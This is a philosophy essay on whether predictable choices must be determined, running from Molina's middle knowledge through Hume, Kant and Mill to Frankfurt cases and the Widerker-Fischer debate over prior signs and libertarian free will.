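# Predictability without determinism, and what it means for attributing agency

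## Predictable choices and determined choices

A choice is predictable if someone can tell beforehand how it will go. It is determined if the past and the laws of nature left only one way for it to go. People often treat these as a single property. Whether they are the same property matters for theories of free will and moral responsibility, and for what counts as an agent. People now also ask what counts as an agent in the case of learned systems, such as language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules.

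Ruth has kept the accounts of a small charity for thirty years. She returns overpayments and reports her own mistakes, and nobody who knows her can remember an exception. One afternoon she pays for something with a twenty, and the shop assistant gives her change for a fifty. Before she has finished counting the notes, a friend standing beside her knows she will hand the extra money back, and she does. His confidence rests on her character. It is natural to think that her character could support such confidence only if it made it impossible for her to keep the money, but it is about as natural to think that she could have kept it and he simply knew she wouldn't.

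According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), Aristotle seems to have recognized the question of whether a person's inner state and circumstances wholly determine each choice, without answering it satisfactorily. His later commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias answered that when a person acts freely, it is open to her to do or not do what she in fact does, even given everything that shapes her.

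### Sufficient conditions and two grades of prediction

A choice is determined if some earlier condition was causally sufficient for it. Causal sufficiency is a stricter requirement than everyday explanations suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer on a normal Saturday when a televised football game starts. The start of the game is enough to send him there unless an asteroid is about to hit his house, or his phone is about to ring with tragic news. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and it might include Ted deciding against the beer. If so, the start of the game does not determine what Ted decides, because it is enough only if he doesn't decide otherwise.

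"She is honest, so she will give it back" has the same open-ended list of exceptions. Philosophers of science therefore mostly define determinism without appeal to everyday causes, as the claim that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens afterwards. If the state of the world in 1900 and the laws entail Ted's trip to the fridge, no exceptions remain. We can then test a single choice by asking whether more than one outcome is possible, given the whole past and the laws.

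The test applies to one choice at a time. *An introduction to real possibilities, indeterminism, and free will* (Müller, Rumberg and Wagner, 2018) represents the possible courses of the world as a tree whose branches share a past and divide towards the future. A situation is deterministic if only one branch leads out of it, and the world is deterministic if the tree never branches. So Ruth's choice could be determined even in a world where much else happens by chance.

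A reliable prediction is a forecast from earlier facts that is nearly always right but could be wrong, while an infallible prediction cannot be wrong. The friend's forecast about Ruth is reliable, and thirty more years of success would not make it infallible, because a forecaster who has always been right could still be wrong. Infallible prediction enters the debate mostly through theology, where God's foreknowledge is the standard example. It is contested whether anyone could infallibly predict an undetermined choice.

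### Four combinations

Whether an event is predictable depends on what a forecaster knows and can work out, while whether it is determined depends only on the past and the laws of nature. A forecaster can know too little about a determined event, or quite a lot about an undetermined one, so an event can have both properties, either one alone, or neither. The examples below of the scratch card, the radium atom and the photon come from Müller and colleagues, who use them to make a different distinction.

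| | Reliably predictable | Not reliably predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Determined** | A lamp that lights whenever someone closes the switch | Which scratch card in the shop carries the prize |
| **Undetermined** | Whether a given radium atom will decay tomorrow | Which way a photon leaves a symmetrical beam splitter |

The printer settles which scratch card wins, but the cards are designed to give the buyer no evidence of which one it is. In a harder case, exact laws fix the path of a ball on a frictionless billiard table with a curved obstacle, but tiny errors in measuring the ball's initial state soon ruin any forecast. A photon has a one-half chance of taking each of two exits, so a forecaster can only guess which it will take.

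On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing about a radium atom today determines whether it will decay tomorrow. But its half-life is about 1,600 years, so the chance of decay on any one day is roughly one in a million. Anyone who predicts that the atom won't decay tomorrow will almost never be wrong, even though both outcomes are possible every time.

The table doesn't depend on whether quantum chance is real, because the lower left cell only has to be a coherent possibility. Bohmian versions of quantum theory are deterministic, and on those versions radium moves up a row. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, argue that modern physics gives no good support to determinism of any kind, even for large objects. Many writers on free will already place human action in the lower left cell, perhaps without noticing. Potter and colleagues quote the philosophers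 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on "almost causal determinism", the doctrine that large-scale events are very nearly, but not strictly, determined. By the definition above, an almost determined choice is undetermined, but a well-informed forecaster could predict it.

People conflate predictability with determinism partly because of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century illustrated determinism with an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and so foresees the whole future. Karl Popper went further in 1982 and defined determinism in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism treats equating the two as a figure of speech. It concludes that for human beings and other finite forecasters, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

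### A vote with a chance of 0.98

As an example of the lower left cell, suppose Jones is about to vote on a motion. Given his complete state and everything else in the world up to that moment, the chance that he votes in favour is 0.98. A forecaster who knows this always predicts "in favour". Over 1,000 cases exactly like this one, she should expect 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 errors, and chance variation will usually put the count between 11 and 29.

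No earlier condition was sufficient even for the 980 or so votes that she predicted correctly. Each of them began from the same state as the 20 in which Jones voted against, and a sufficient condition would have produced a vote in favour every time. She was therefore right about 98 per cent of the votes, although none of them was determined.

Jones's convictions can cause his vote without determining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a woman, Elena, who sees strong reasons for one option and weaker reasons for another. On the theory that the example illustrates, her recognition of the stronger reasons causes her decision, but until she makes it there is still a chance that she won't. The idea that a cause can make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it became popular only in the twentieth century. Before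 then, anyone who granted that character causes choices would have found it hard to deny that character determines them.

The example stipulates that 0.98 is the chance given *everything* earlier, including any factors hidden from the forecaster. In a different version, a headache she cannot detect is present in 2 per cent of cases and always makes Jones vote against, while its absence always makes him vote in favour. Every vote is then determined, but the forecaster still makes about 20 errors in 1,000. Her record is the same in both versions, so we cannot tell from the record alone which is true.

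A perfect record doesn't show much either. A forecaster with a 0.98 chance of predicting each vote correctly has about an even chance of getting all 34 right (0.98^34 ≈ 0.50). Ruth's friend may therefore have a perfect score even if the choices are undetermined and the friend's predictions are only reliable, not infallible.

### Probability 1 and necessity

The gap between predictable and determined choices does not close as the probability of a choice rises. Mathematically, even a probability of 1 does not mean that the choice had to happen.

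Suppose a pointer spins and stops somewhere on a continuous dial, and nothing earlier determines where. The dial's circumference is 1, and the chance of the pointer stopping in any arc equals the arc's length. Any exact point *x* lies inside an arc of length 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. The chance of stopping exactly at *x* can be no greater than any of these lengths, so it is 0, and the chance of missing *x* is 1. Yet the pointer does stop at some point, *y*, so the statement "the pointer will miss *y*" had probability 1 before the spin and turned out to be false.

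So a forecaster can have probability 1 of being right and still be fallible. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* makes the same point with a dartboard, and adds that the dart need not be infinitely fine as long as its possible positions form a continuum.

Many philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, have wanted a different rule, called regularity, which assigns probability 0 only to impossible events. They sensibly want possible events to be more likely than impossible ones. Satisfying the rule on a fair dial requires infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The probability of missing *x* is then infinitesimally less than 1.

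The paper shows a drawback of this, and its argument also applies to the dial. Suppose we mark *x*, then the point one radian further round, and so on without end. No two marks coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. If we then rotate the whole set of marks by one radian, we get the old set without *x*. Regularity requires the rotated set to be less probable than the original, since it lacks a possible outcome, although the two differ only by a turn of the dial. Regularity therefore rules out a dial whose probabilities are unchanged by rotation. That seems a lot to give up for a neater link between probability and possibility. Accepting regularity also wouldn't help anyone who wants to infer determination from a forecaster's success, because an infinitesimal chance of the other outcome is still a chance, and no track record could reveal it.

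### Could they have done otherwise?

Much of the interest in whether Jones's vote was determined comes from the principle of alternate possibilities (PAP), which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Ordinary practice seems to support it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), we blame Kurt for stealing John's lunch until we learn that Kurt had been brainwashed and had to do it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt named the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) and argued that it is false, using a story about a standby controller who would have forced the act but never needs to. Until then, nearly everyone had accepted PAP in some form, but they disagreed about what "could have done otherwise" means.

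Compatibilists hold that a determined choice can still be free or responsible. They have traditionally read "could have" conditionally, so that "Ruth could have kept the money" means she would have kept it if she had chosen to. That can be true even if the past and the laws of nature fixed her actual choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will illustrates a known weakness of this reading with Luke, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. He would go if he chose to, so the conditional reading implies that he can go, when he plainly can't. A compatibilist may look for a better analysis, or may follow Frankfurt and give up the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP).

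Libertarians about free will hold that people act freely and that a free choice cannot be determined. They usually read "could have done otherwise" as requiring that another choice was possible with everything up to that moment held fixed. Determinism rules out that possibility, but reliable predictability does not, since a forecaster can be right about Jones's vote 98 times in 100 even if Jones could have voted the other way each time.

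Still, the fact that an action is possible doesn't mean that a person is able to do it. It is logically possible for a skydiver to float in mid-air, but no skydiver can do it. Critics also raise a related worry about luck. If Jones could have voted the other way with exactly the same past, then nothing about him beforehand seems to explain why he voted as he did. Libertarians have replies, and the dispute is unresolved. The 0.98 example removes the objection to their view that predictable people cannot be choosing freely, but it doesn't explain what free choice is.

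### Agency, free will and responsibility

Discussions of predictable choice easily conflate agency, free will, and moral responsibility. Agency here means acting on goals and on representations of how things are. Free will is the kind of control over what one does that makes an act up to the person. Moral responsibility is most commonly taken to mean deserving praise or blame for the act.

Agency, free will and moral responsibility do not always occur together. An addict who takes a drug from an irresistible urge seems to be doing something, in a way that a person who blushes or stumbles is not. That looks like agency without free will. Suppose that Kurt was never brainwashed and took John's lunch because he reasonably mistook it for his own. He may have acted freely, but we are much less inclined to blame him because he didn't know the lunch was John's. Müller and colleagues treat agency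 as more basic than free will and moral responsibility, and they count other animals as agents too.

Some philosophers reject this ordering. They hold that nothing counts as an action unless the person had the power to do something else, so they have to explain away the addict's case. Their view implies that nobody acts in a determined world, and whether that is acceptable is disputed. Even these philosophers have no reason to think that prediction threatens agency, because they require an alternative, and a reliably predictable choice can have one.

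For everyone else, predictability counts in favor of agency, if it bears on agency at all. Ruth's friend made his forecast by considering what she cares about and what she could see in her hand. If forecasts made that way keep coming true, that is some evidence that she acts on goals and representations, but no evidence about whether the past left her a choice.

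## Character, middle knowledge and Frankfurt's example, 1588 to 1982

Ruth's friend can be nearly sure that she will hand back the extra money, but he could be wrong. Sixteenth-century Catholic theologians needed God's predictions to be certain, because his plan for history was supposed to cover every detail and never fail. The Jesuits among them also believed that many human choices are undetermined. Luis de Molina (1535–1600), a Spanish Jesuit who spent much of his career in Portugal, tried to explain how God could infallibly predict such choices through what is called middle knowledge. Jesuits at Coimbra and Évora had taught the doctrine since the 1560s, and Molina's colleague Pedro da Fonseca also claimed to have invented it. But Andersen (2023) notes in *Middle Knowledge* that Molina was the first to print it, in a book usually called the *Concordia* (Lisbon, 1588).

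### Three kinds of divine knowledge

Molina called an agent free if, with everything required for acting in place, the agent can either act or not act. This is the libertarian reading of "could have done otherwise". Christoph Jäger discusses the definition in his introduction to Molina's *Göttlicher Plan und menschliche Freiheit*, a Latin and German edition of a central chapter of the *Concordia*. Molina's Dominican opponents, led by Domingo Báñez, held that God moves the human will in a way that guarantees the act he intends, and that the act is still free. Molina thought such a guarantee would destroy freedom, so he needed another account of how God knows what people will do.

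His account distinguishes three kinds of knowledge, which are easiest to see in one of his favourite examples. In the Gospels, Peter is asked on the night before the crucifixion whether he is a follower of Jesus, and he denies it three times.

| | What God knows about Peter | Could it have been false? | Does it depend on God's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural knowledge** | If asked, he could deny it and could admit it | No | No |
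| **Middle knowledge** | If asked, he would freely deny it | Yes | No |
| **Free knowledge** | He will be asked, and he will deny it | Yes | Yes |

Natural knowledge covers necessary truths, including truths about what is possible. From it God knows which answers Peter could give, but not which one he would give. It cannot be a necessary truth that Peter would deny knowing Jesus, because then he could not have admitted it. God cannot have decreed the denial either, because then God would have settled Peter's choice for him. So Molina placed knowledge of such facts between natural knowledge and God's knowledge of what he has decreed, and called it middle knowledge. It covers would-conditionals, which are statements of what a person would freely choose in given circumstances.

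The prediction then takes three steps. God knows that if Peter were asked, he would freely deny being a follower. God decides to create a world in which Peter is asked. It follows that Peter will deny it, and God knows this without looking ahead. God's decision brings about the question, but the answer is up to Peter, who has the power to give the other one. If Peter would have answered differently, a different would-conditional would have been true, and God would have known that one instead. The steps are ordered by explanation rather than time, since Molina placed God outside time.

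In *More on Molinism*, Fischer (2009) accepts that Molinism is an elegant model of how God could govern free creatures, but denies that it answers the argument that foreknowledge rules out freedom.

### What the knowledge rests on

The prediction is only as reliable as its first step, so it matters what makes it true that Peter would deny being a follower, and how God knows it. In his definition of middle knowledge, Molina appeals to God's supreme and inscrutable comprehension of every free will, by which God sees what that will would do out of its own innate freedom. He does not mention character there, or say that God knows what Peter would do by seeing that he is timid.

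In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977), the American philosopher Robert Adams quotes a companion passage in which Molina attributes the certainty of middle knowledge to "the depth and unlimited perfection of the divine intellect". Molina adds that God knows for certain what is in itself uncertain. He therefore bases this knowledge on God's power as a knower. The later use of "Molinism" for the view that facts about character make would-conditionals true goes beyond Molina's definition.

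Francisco Suárez, a younger Jesuit who also believed in middle knowledge, found Molina's explanation absurd. He argued that to comprehend something is already to understand everything there is to understand about it, so even God cannot understand more. Adams agrees, since the difficulty is how there can be a truth about what Peter would freely do, and the excellence of God's mind does not explain that.

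Suárez proposed that, for each possible situation, every possible person has the property of being someone who would freely act in a particular way. Nothing else about the person explains why they have that property rather than another. Adams calls this the "least clearly unsatisfactory" explanation, mainly because it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand an unanalysable property. Adams says he does not understand it himself.

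### Would and would probably

Adams develops his objection through a biblical story that the Jesuits used as evidence. David is in the city of Keilah, and King Saul plans to besiege it to capture him. David asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. The Jesuits concluded that God knew would-conditionals such as "If David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city."

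Adams looks for something that could make it true that Saul would have attacked if David had stayed, and rules out each candidate. An ordinary prediction can be true because the predicted event occurs, but this siege never occurred. David's staying does not logically require a siege. If it causally required one, given the rest of the situation, Saul would not have acted freely. Nor would he have acted freely if God intended to make him attack should David stay. *Middle Knowledge* (Adams 1973), an abstract of the same argument, also considers this last possibility.

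That leaves Saul's intentions and character. But a free person can act out of character or fail to carry out an intention, so these facts support only the weaker claim that Saul would *probably* besiege the city if David stayed. A prudent David could act on that probability, but it would not be enough for an infallible God to make a plan guaranteed to succeed.

Suárez had anticipated this move. He argued that saying Saul would probably attack is just a hesitant way of saying that he would. Adams replies that "probably" belongs inside the conditional. On his reading, if David stayed, there would definitely be facts about Saul that made an attack probable. For example, it can be definitely true that if the motion came up, Jones would have a 0.98 chance of voting for it, although nothing in his state makes it true that he *would* vote for it. Nor does it follow that he would vote against it.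 Adams thinks that both statements may fail to be true, and that we can say only that Jones might vote either way.

Adams is most troubled by an ordinary example. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of ground beef, and the butcher had it to sell, the butcher would certainly have sold it to him. We say this while supposing that the butcher has free will. Adams sees three ways to understand it. Perhaps the butcher would only probably have sold the meat, and we ignore a minute chance that he would refuse. Perhaps his character and dispositions would have determined the sale. Or perhaps they would have made it absolutely certain without determining it. Adams rejects the third because he cannot see what "making certain" could be if it is not causal determination, though he admits that he is not altogether content with the other two.

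His reason for rejecting it seems to me the central point, and it applies to Ruth as well. Her friend may feel certain, but her character justifies that certainty only if it determines her choice. Otherwise it justifies a little less than certainty. Anyone who wants both a completely certain forecast from character and an undetermined choice has to explain what connects them.

### Plantinga's answer

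In *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), the American philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga had developed a theory much like Molina's. He explained would-conditionals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If David stayed, Saul would besiege the city" is true if some world in which David stays and Saul besieges the city is more similar to the actual world than any in which David stays and Saul does not.

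Adams answers that the result depends on which similarities count. A world in which David stays and no siege follows may well have a history closer to the actual one, but that is no reason to think Saul would have left him alone. If similarity of character decides the matter, the theory conflicts with our belief that people might have acted out of character. God is also supposed to use would-conditionals in deciding which world to make actual. On this theory, their truth depends on which worlds are most similar to the actual one, and that depends on which world is actual, so God would have the information too late to use it.

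Plantinga also gave an example meant to show that we know such truths. Curley Smith, a fictional mayor of Boston, accepts a bribe of $35,000. Surely he would also have accepted $36,000. Adams agrees, but points out that Smith actually took a bribe, and that a slightly larger one would not have made him less likely to do so. The claim about Saul lacks this kind of support because he never actually besieged Keilah.

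In his "Reply to Robert M. Adams" (1985), Plantinga questioned the demand for something that makes would-conditionals true. Suppose a person freely did something yesterday. No cause necessitated her act, so the only ground we can give for the truth that she did it is that she did. In the same way, Plantinga argued, we can say that a person is simply such that she would have acted in a certain way if the occasion had arisen. He found it more obvious that some would-conditionals about free acts can be true than that every truth needs the kind of ground Adams wanted.

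The parallel is imperfect, since yesterday's act at least took place. But Plantinga is right that the general demand is hard to meet. In his introduction to Molina, Jäger gives the example that there are no hobbits, which is true even though it is hard to name any *thing* that makes it true. He also thinks that critics need to explain everyday speech. When a stranger says, "I would tell you the way if I knew it," nobody replies that this is false. One could say that the stranger means "probably", but Jäger objects that speakers usually add the word when they mean it. In *A defense of middle knowledge*, Richard Otte (1987) sides with the Molinists, but concedes that he has not shown that such conditionals can be true, just as Adams has not shown that they cannot.

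Even if Plantinga is right, his answer is of little use to Ruth's friend. It defends would-conditionals by holding that they need no support from a person's character, but character is what the friend has to go on. There may be a further fact that Ruth would freely return the money, but the friend can learn it only through evidence that makes it probable.

### Hume, Kant and Mill on predicting conduct

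Other philosophers had long accepted one reading of the butcher example, that his character determines what he does. David Hume defended it in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) by pointing to how regular human conduct is. Hume wrote that a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to "fly away like a feather" as to find it there an hour later. He also wrote that a prisoner takes his gaoler's obstinacy into account just as he does the walls.

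Hume used "necessity" to mean only that one kind of event constantly follows another and that we come to infer the second from the first. If certain acts regularly follow from motives and character, those acts are necessary in his sense. He defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", and a person can have that power even when her motives determine her will. Hume even thought that blame requires a causal link, because an act that didn't come from something lasting in a person's character would not reflect on her.

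Hume's evidence does not establish his conclusion. People sometimes surprise us, and Hume attributed this to hidden causes, as a clockmaker blames a speck of dust when a clock stops. He may be right, but, as with Jones's votes, we cannot tell from the record alone whether hidden causes or chance produced the exceptions.

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if we had deep enough insight into a person's way of thinking, and knew every incentive and outside occasion acting on it, we could calculate that person's future conduct as certainly as "a lunar or solar eclipse" and still maintain that the person was free. He held that everything a person does in time follows necessarily from earlier conditions, but that the person as a thing in itself stands outside time and is not subject to them. This reason differs from Hume's, and Kant called it a "wretched subterfuge"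 to count an act as free merely because its causes lie inside the person.

John Stuart Mill agreed in *A System of Logic* (1843) that someone who knew a person thoroughly, along with all the inducements acting on her, could foretell her conduct as surely as any physical event. He thought this was compatible with freedom: "We may be free, and yet another may have reason to be perfectly certain" how we will use our freedom. He disliked the word "necessity" because it suggests a cause that nothing could counteract, whereas people who want to change their own characters sometimes can.

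All three accept that conduct is determined, although Kant accepts this only for conduct as it appears in time. So none of them describes a certain forecast of an undetermined choice. They argue that predictability does not reduce whatever freedom is compatible with determination. Mill also noted that religious defenders of free will had always thought it consistent with God's foreknowledge, and "if with divine, then with any other foreknowledge". This is inadequate as an answer to Molina, because Mill's forecaster works from causes that settle the outcome, while Molina's God was supposed to foresee choices without relying on such causes.

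### Frankfurt's standby controller

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper used prediction in a new way, in a story meant to counter PAP. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear to Black, who is "an excellent judge of such things", that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will use threats, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain to make him decide on the act. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

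Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. Yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who played no part in what he did. Frankfurt concluded that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without being the reason the person performs it. In place of PAP, he proposed that people are not responsible for what they do if they do it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Philosophers now call stories with this structure Frankfurt cases.

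Black can remain idle only if he can tell in advance what Jones will decide. If he had to wait for the decision itself, Jones would already have been able to decide the other way. Frankfurt dealt with this in a footnote. Suppose Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. Black can then predict the decision from the twitch. Frankfurt denied that this assumes determinism. He granted that there must be some causal relation between Jones's state when he twitches and what he does next, but held that nothing earlier need have determined that state. His reply leaves open whether the state determines the decision. If it does, the decision counts as determined under the definition used here, even if the twitch was not.

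David Blumenfeld's "The Principle of Alternate Possibilities" (1971) moved the sign from Frankfurt's footnote into the example itself. A man's reddening face would trigger the intervention, so nobody needs to be a good judge of character. Frankfurt's twitch was already a prior sign, an earlier state from which a controller can tell what the person will decide, though later writers often credit Blumenfeld with the idea.

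The later dispute centred on the version in John Martin Fischer's "Responsibility and Control", in volume 79 of the *Journal of Philosophy* (1982), which Widerker (1995) quotes at length in *Libertarian Freedom and the Avoidability of Decisions*. Black is now a neurosurgeon. While removing a tumour from Jones's brain, he secretly installs a mechanism through which a computer can monitor and control what Jones does. An election is coming, and Jones cannot avoid deciding to vote for either Reagan or Carter. If he shows an inclination to decide for Carter, the computer will make him decide for Reagan and vote that way. Jones decides for Reagan on his own, so the computer only keeps monitoring him.

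Fischer claimed that Jones is responsible for this decision even though he could not have avoided it, and even if nothing determined it. He wrote that "nothing about Frankfurt's example requires the actual sequence" leading to the decision to be deterministic. The computer affects only what would have happened if Jones had leaned towards Carter, so his actual decision can be as undetermined as any libertarian wants.

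This last claim extended Frankfurt's argument to libertarians, whom it might not otherwise have persuaded. Libertarians deny that anyone is responsible for a determined choice, at least unless they are responsible for what determined it, so a Frankfurt case that relied on determination would give them no reason to abandon PAP. If Fischer was right, they could keep this view of determined choices but would have to stop requiring that a responsible person could have decided otherwise. Several philosophers, including Eleonore Stump, Norman Kretzmann and Linda Zagzebski, went on to develop libertarian theories without that requirement.

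The example then depends on the inclination that the computer monitors. Jones must be unable to decide for Carter without first showing this inclination, or the computer could fail to stop him. But its absence must not determine that he decides for Reagan. Widerker argued that Fischer's example could not meet both conditions.

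## The exchange between Widerker and Fischer, 1995 to 1999

In January 1995, the journal *Faith and Philosophy* published an objection to Fischer's voting example by David Widerker of Bar-Ilan University, followed by Fischer's reply. Widerker answered in 1996 with his colleague Charlotte Katzoff. In 1999, Daniel Speak defended Fischer, though reluctantly, because he sympathized with the libertarians. Much of the dispute was about the prior sign that Black's device monitors and how much that sign must guarantee.

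### Widerker's argument

Suppose that just before Jones decides, he has the power to decide for Carter. Then there is a possible world exactly like the actual one up to that moment in which he uses the power. In that world he would show an inclination towards Carter, the device would detect it, and he would end up deciding for Reagan. So he would not decide for Carter after all, and the supposition must be false. Widerker thinks Fischer must have reasoned in this way. He objects that the proof works only if Jones cannot decide for Carter without first showing the inclination. His argument has five steps:

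1. The device makes it impossible for Jones to decide for Carter only if an inclination towards Carter is causally necessary for that decision. Otherwise Jones could decide for Carter while the device stayed idle.
2. If the inclination is causally necessary for deciding for Carter, its absence is causally sufficient for not deciding for Carter.
3. Jones showed no inclination towards Carter. So a condition that held before his decision was causally sufficient for his not deciding for Carter.
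4. Jones had to decide for one of the two candidates. So the same condition was causally sufficient for his deciding for Reagan.
5. His decision for Reagan was therefore determined, which contradicts Fischer's description of the case.

Step 2 follows from what "necessary" means. If a fire needs oxygen, a lack of oxygen is enough to prevent one. Step 4 uses Fischer's stipulation that Jones cannot stay undecided, which Fischer himself needs because otherwise Jones could avoid deciding for Reagan by not deciding at all. The argument depends most on step 1. Libertarians often say that people can decide against their inclinations, and if Jones can, a device triggered by an inclination may miss his decision. The argument applies equally to the twitch in Frankfurt's footnote and to any other prior sign.

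Fischer (1982) had already considered a related objection in *Responsibility and Control*. Black's readiness to intervene guarantees that Jones will vote for Reagan one way or another, so someone might say that the vote is determined. Fischer replied that an act is determined only if every event in the sequence leading to it was inevitable, and Jones's deciding on his own was not inevitable. He also argued that anyone who knows about Black can predict the vote without knowing whether Jones or the device will produce it, so "a wedge can be driven between determination and predictability".

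Widerker answers that Fischer's definition of "determined" is too demanding. If one person freely gives another an irresistible desire, the act that follows is determined, even though nothing made the first person do it. An act needs only one sufficient condition to be determined, as it does under the definition used here. Fischer draws a real distinction, but it applies to a forecast that covers two possible routes to the same vote. Widerker's five steps concern the route Jones actually took, which could end only one way once the device had found no inclination towards Carter.

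Fischer might instead treat the inclination as the first part of the decision rather than as an earlier condition. Widerker replies that the libertarian will then insist that Jones must have been able to form a different inclination. He also thinks that a decision is a mental act without parts, because although people can be in the process of reaching a decision, it makes no sense to say that Jones has not yet finished deciding for Reagan. Ordinary speech is weak evidence about how decisions happen, but Widerker's first reply doesn't depend on it.

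### "Will probably" and "will freely"

Fischer has another argument that the decision was unavoidable. If Jones shows an inclination towards Reagan, he will decide for Reagan, and if he doesn't, the device will make him decide for Reagan. So he decides for Reagan in every possible future. Here the device responds when Jones shows no such inclination, and the argument depends on the claim that he will decide for Reagan if he does show one.

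A libertarian cannot accept this claim if it means that the sign is causally sufficient for the decision. Widerker offers two other readings. On the first, the claim means that Jones will *probably* decide for Reagan, which is how Adams read the claim about Saul. Jones may then still act out of character and decide for Carter, and the device will not intervene.

The claim may also mean that Jones will *freely* decide for Reagan, which makes it a would-conditional of the kind Plantinga defended. If Black knows this, he can be sure of getting the decision he wants, but Widerker says that this knowledge takes no power away from Jones. Someone may know that Widerker will freely tell him the time if asked. When he asks, Widerker tells him, but Widerker could still have kept quiet.

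*Libertarianism And Avoidability* (Fischer 1995) makes two objections to the comparison. First, there is no reason to think that Widerker *would* answer, only that he probably would. Second, nobody is standing by to force him. This second difference matters less than it seems, because Black's device intervenes only if the Reagan sign is missing. Once Jones has shown the sign, the device will do nothing, whatever he decides, so from then on he is in the same position as a man who has been asked the time.

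Fischer also objects that Widerker cannot assume that deciding freely includes being able to decide otherwise, since that is part of what they are arguing about. In *Avoidability and Libertarianism* (1996), Widerker and Katzoff reply that the burden of proof is on Fischer. They seem right, because Fischer is offering a counterexample to PAP and so has to show that Jones could not have decided otherwise.

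### The dilemma argument

The same reasoning applies to any Frankfurt case that relies on a prior sign. Widerker gave the general version in a second 1995 paper, published in the *Philosophical Review*. The American philosopher Robert Kane had published a similar argument in 1985. Cain (2014) sets out both in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*.

In the example Cain takes from Widerker's second paper, Black wants Jones to decide to kill Smith. Shortly before the decision is due, Black checks whether Jones blushes. If he does, Black leaves him alone. Otherwise, the device takes over. Jones blushes and then decides on his own to kill Smith. According to the dilemma argument, if the blush indicates that something causally sufficient for the decision is already present, the decision is determined, and a libertarian will not agree that Jones is responsible for it. If the blush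 does not indicate this, Jones may still be able to decide otherwise, so the story gives no reason to reject PAP.

In Kane's version, if Jones's choice is undetermined until he makes it, Black cannot know what it will be until it is too late to intervene. If Black acts earlier to ensure the choice, Black is responsible for it. Kane does not need to claim that Black cannot know, because Black might have an excellent forecast, which would be knowledge on some accounts. But if Black's device relies on a merely reliable forecast, Jones is still able to choose otherwise every time.

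The argument doesn't move compatibilists, who can accept that the blush determines the decision and still hold Jones responsible. It targets only Fischer's claim that a Frankfurt case should persuade libertarians, and it has been influential on that question. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, refers to the widespread acceptance of some combination of this dilemma and other defences of PAP. Alfred Mele and David Robb built the case in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) to escape the dilemma, and Widerker and Goetz, in *Fischer against the dilemma defence*, defended it against a later argument by Fischer.

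Cain finds an ambiguity in Kane's version. Calling a choice undetermined until it happens may mean that no single earlier moment settles it, or that the whole earlier history doesn't settle it. The two meanings differ if time is continuous. Cain imagines a universe containing one atom, which moves at random but never jumps. A controller wants it to be at point P at noon. He lets it wander as long as it stays within a tenth of a metre of P during the last tenth of a second, within a hundredth of a metre during the last hundredth of a second, and so on without end. If the atom breaks a limit, he always has some time left to take over.

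Suppose the atom never breaks a limit. At each moment before noon, its own motion has not yet settled where it will be at noon. But a continuous path that stays within all the limits can end only at P. So the controller gets what he wanted without acting, even though no earlier moment settled the outcome.

An outcome counts as determined here if the whole past leaves no other outcome open, so the atom's final position is determined. Cain thinks this definition is too broad, because it would make even his wildly random universe too deterministic for free choice. He has a point, and his example shows that Kane's argument is not a proof. But the example works only because the atom's final position is the limit of its earlier positions. A controller could use the same method on a person only if her decision were likewise the limit of her earlier states, and Cain gives no reason to think it would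 be.

Cain agrees that the atom does not refute Widerker's version, because Black checks for the blush at one fixed time. But he objects that this version covers only cases with such a cut-off. Fischer's voting example has one as Widerker and Fischer discuss it, because both suppose that the sign appears at a particular time before the decision.

### Fischer's appeal to character

Fischer called Widerker's criticism "very insightful", but he thought it assumed that the sign can guarantee the decision only by being causally sufficient for it. Fischer suggested that other facts about Jones, such as his values, his character and the arrangement of his motives, might make it true that he *will* decide for Reagan once he shows the sign. These facts would be non-causal, or at least would not amount to a causally sufficient condition. Someone who knew them could in principle know the decision in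 advance. Fischer calls this view Molinism. He objected only that Widerker had assumed it was false without argument, and did not claim that it was true.

The view would explain how Black could predict an undetermined decision, but it wouldn't yet show that Jones could not have avoided it. For that Fischer uses the fixity of the past, the principle that nobody can now act in a way that would require the past to have been different. He reasons as follows:

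1. It is true that if Jones shows the Reagan sign, he will decide for Reagan.
2. Jones has shown the Reagan sign.
3. So his deciding for Carter would require that he had not shown it.
4. So he can decide for Carter only if he can act in a way that would require a different past.
5. Nobody can do that, so Jones cannot decide for Carter.

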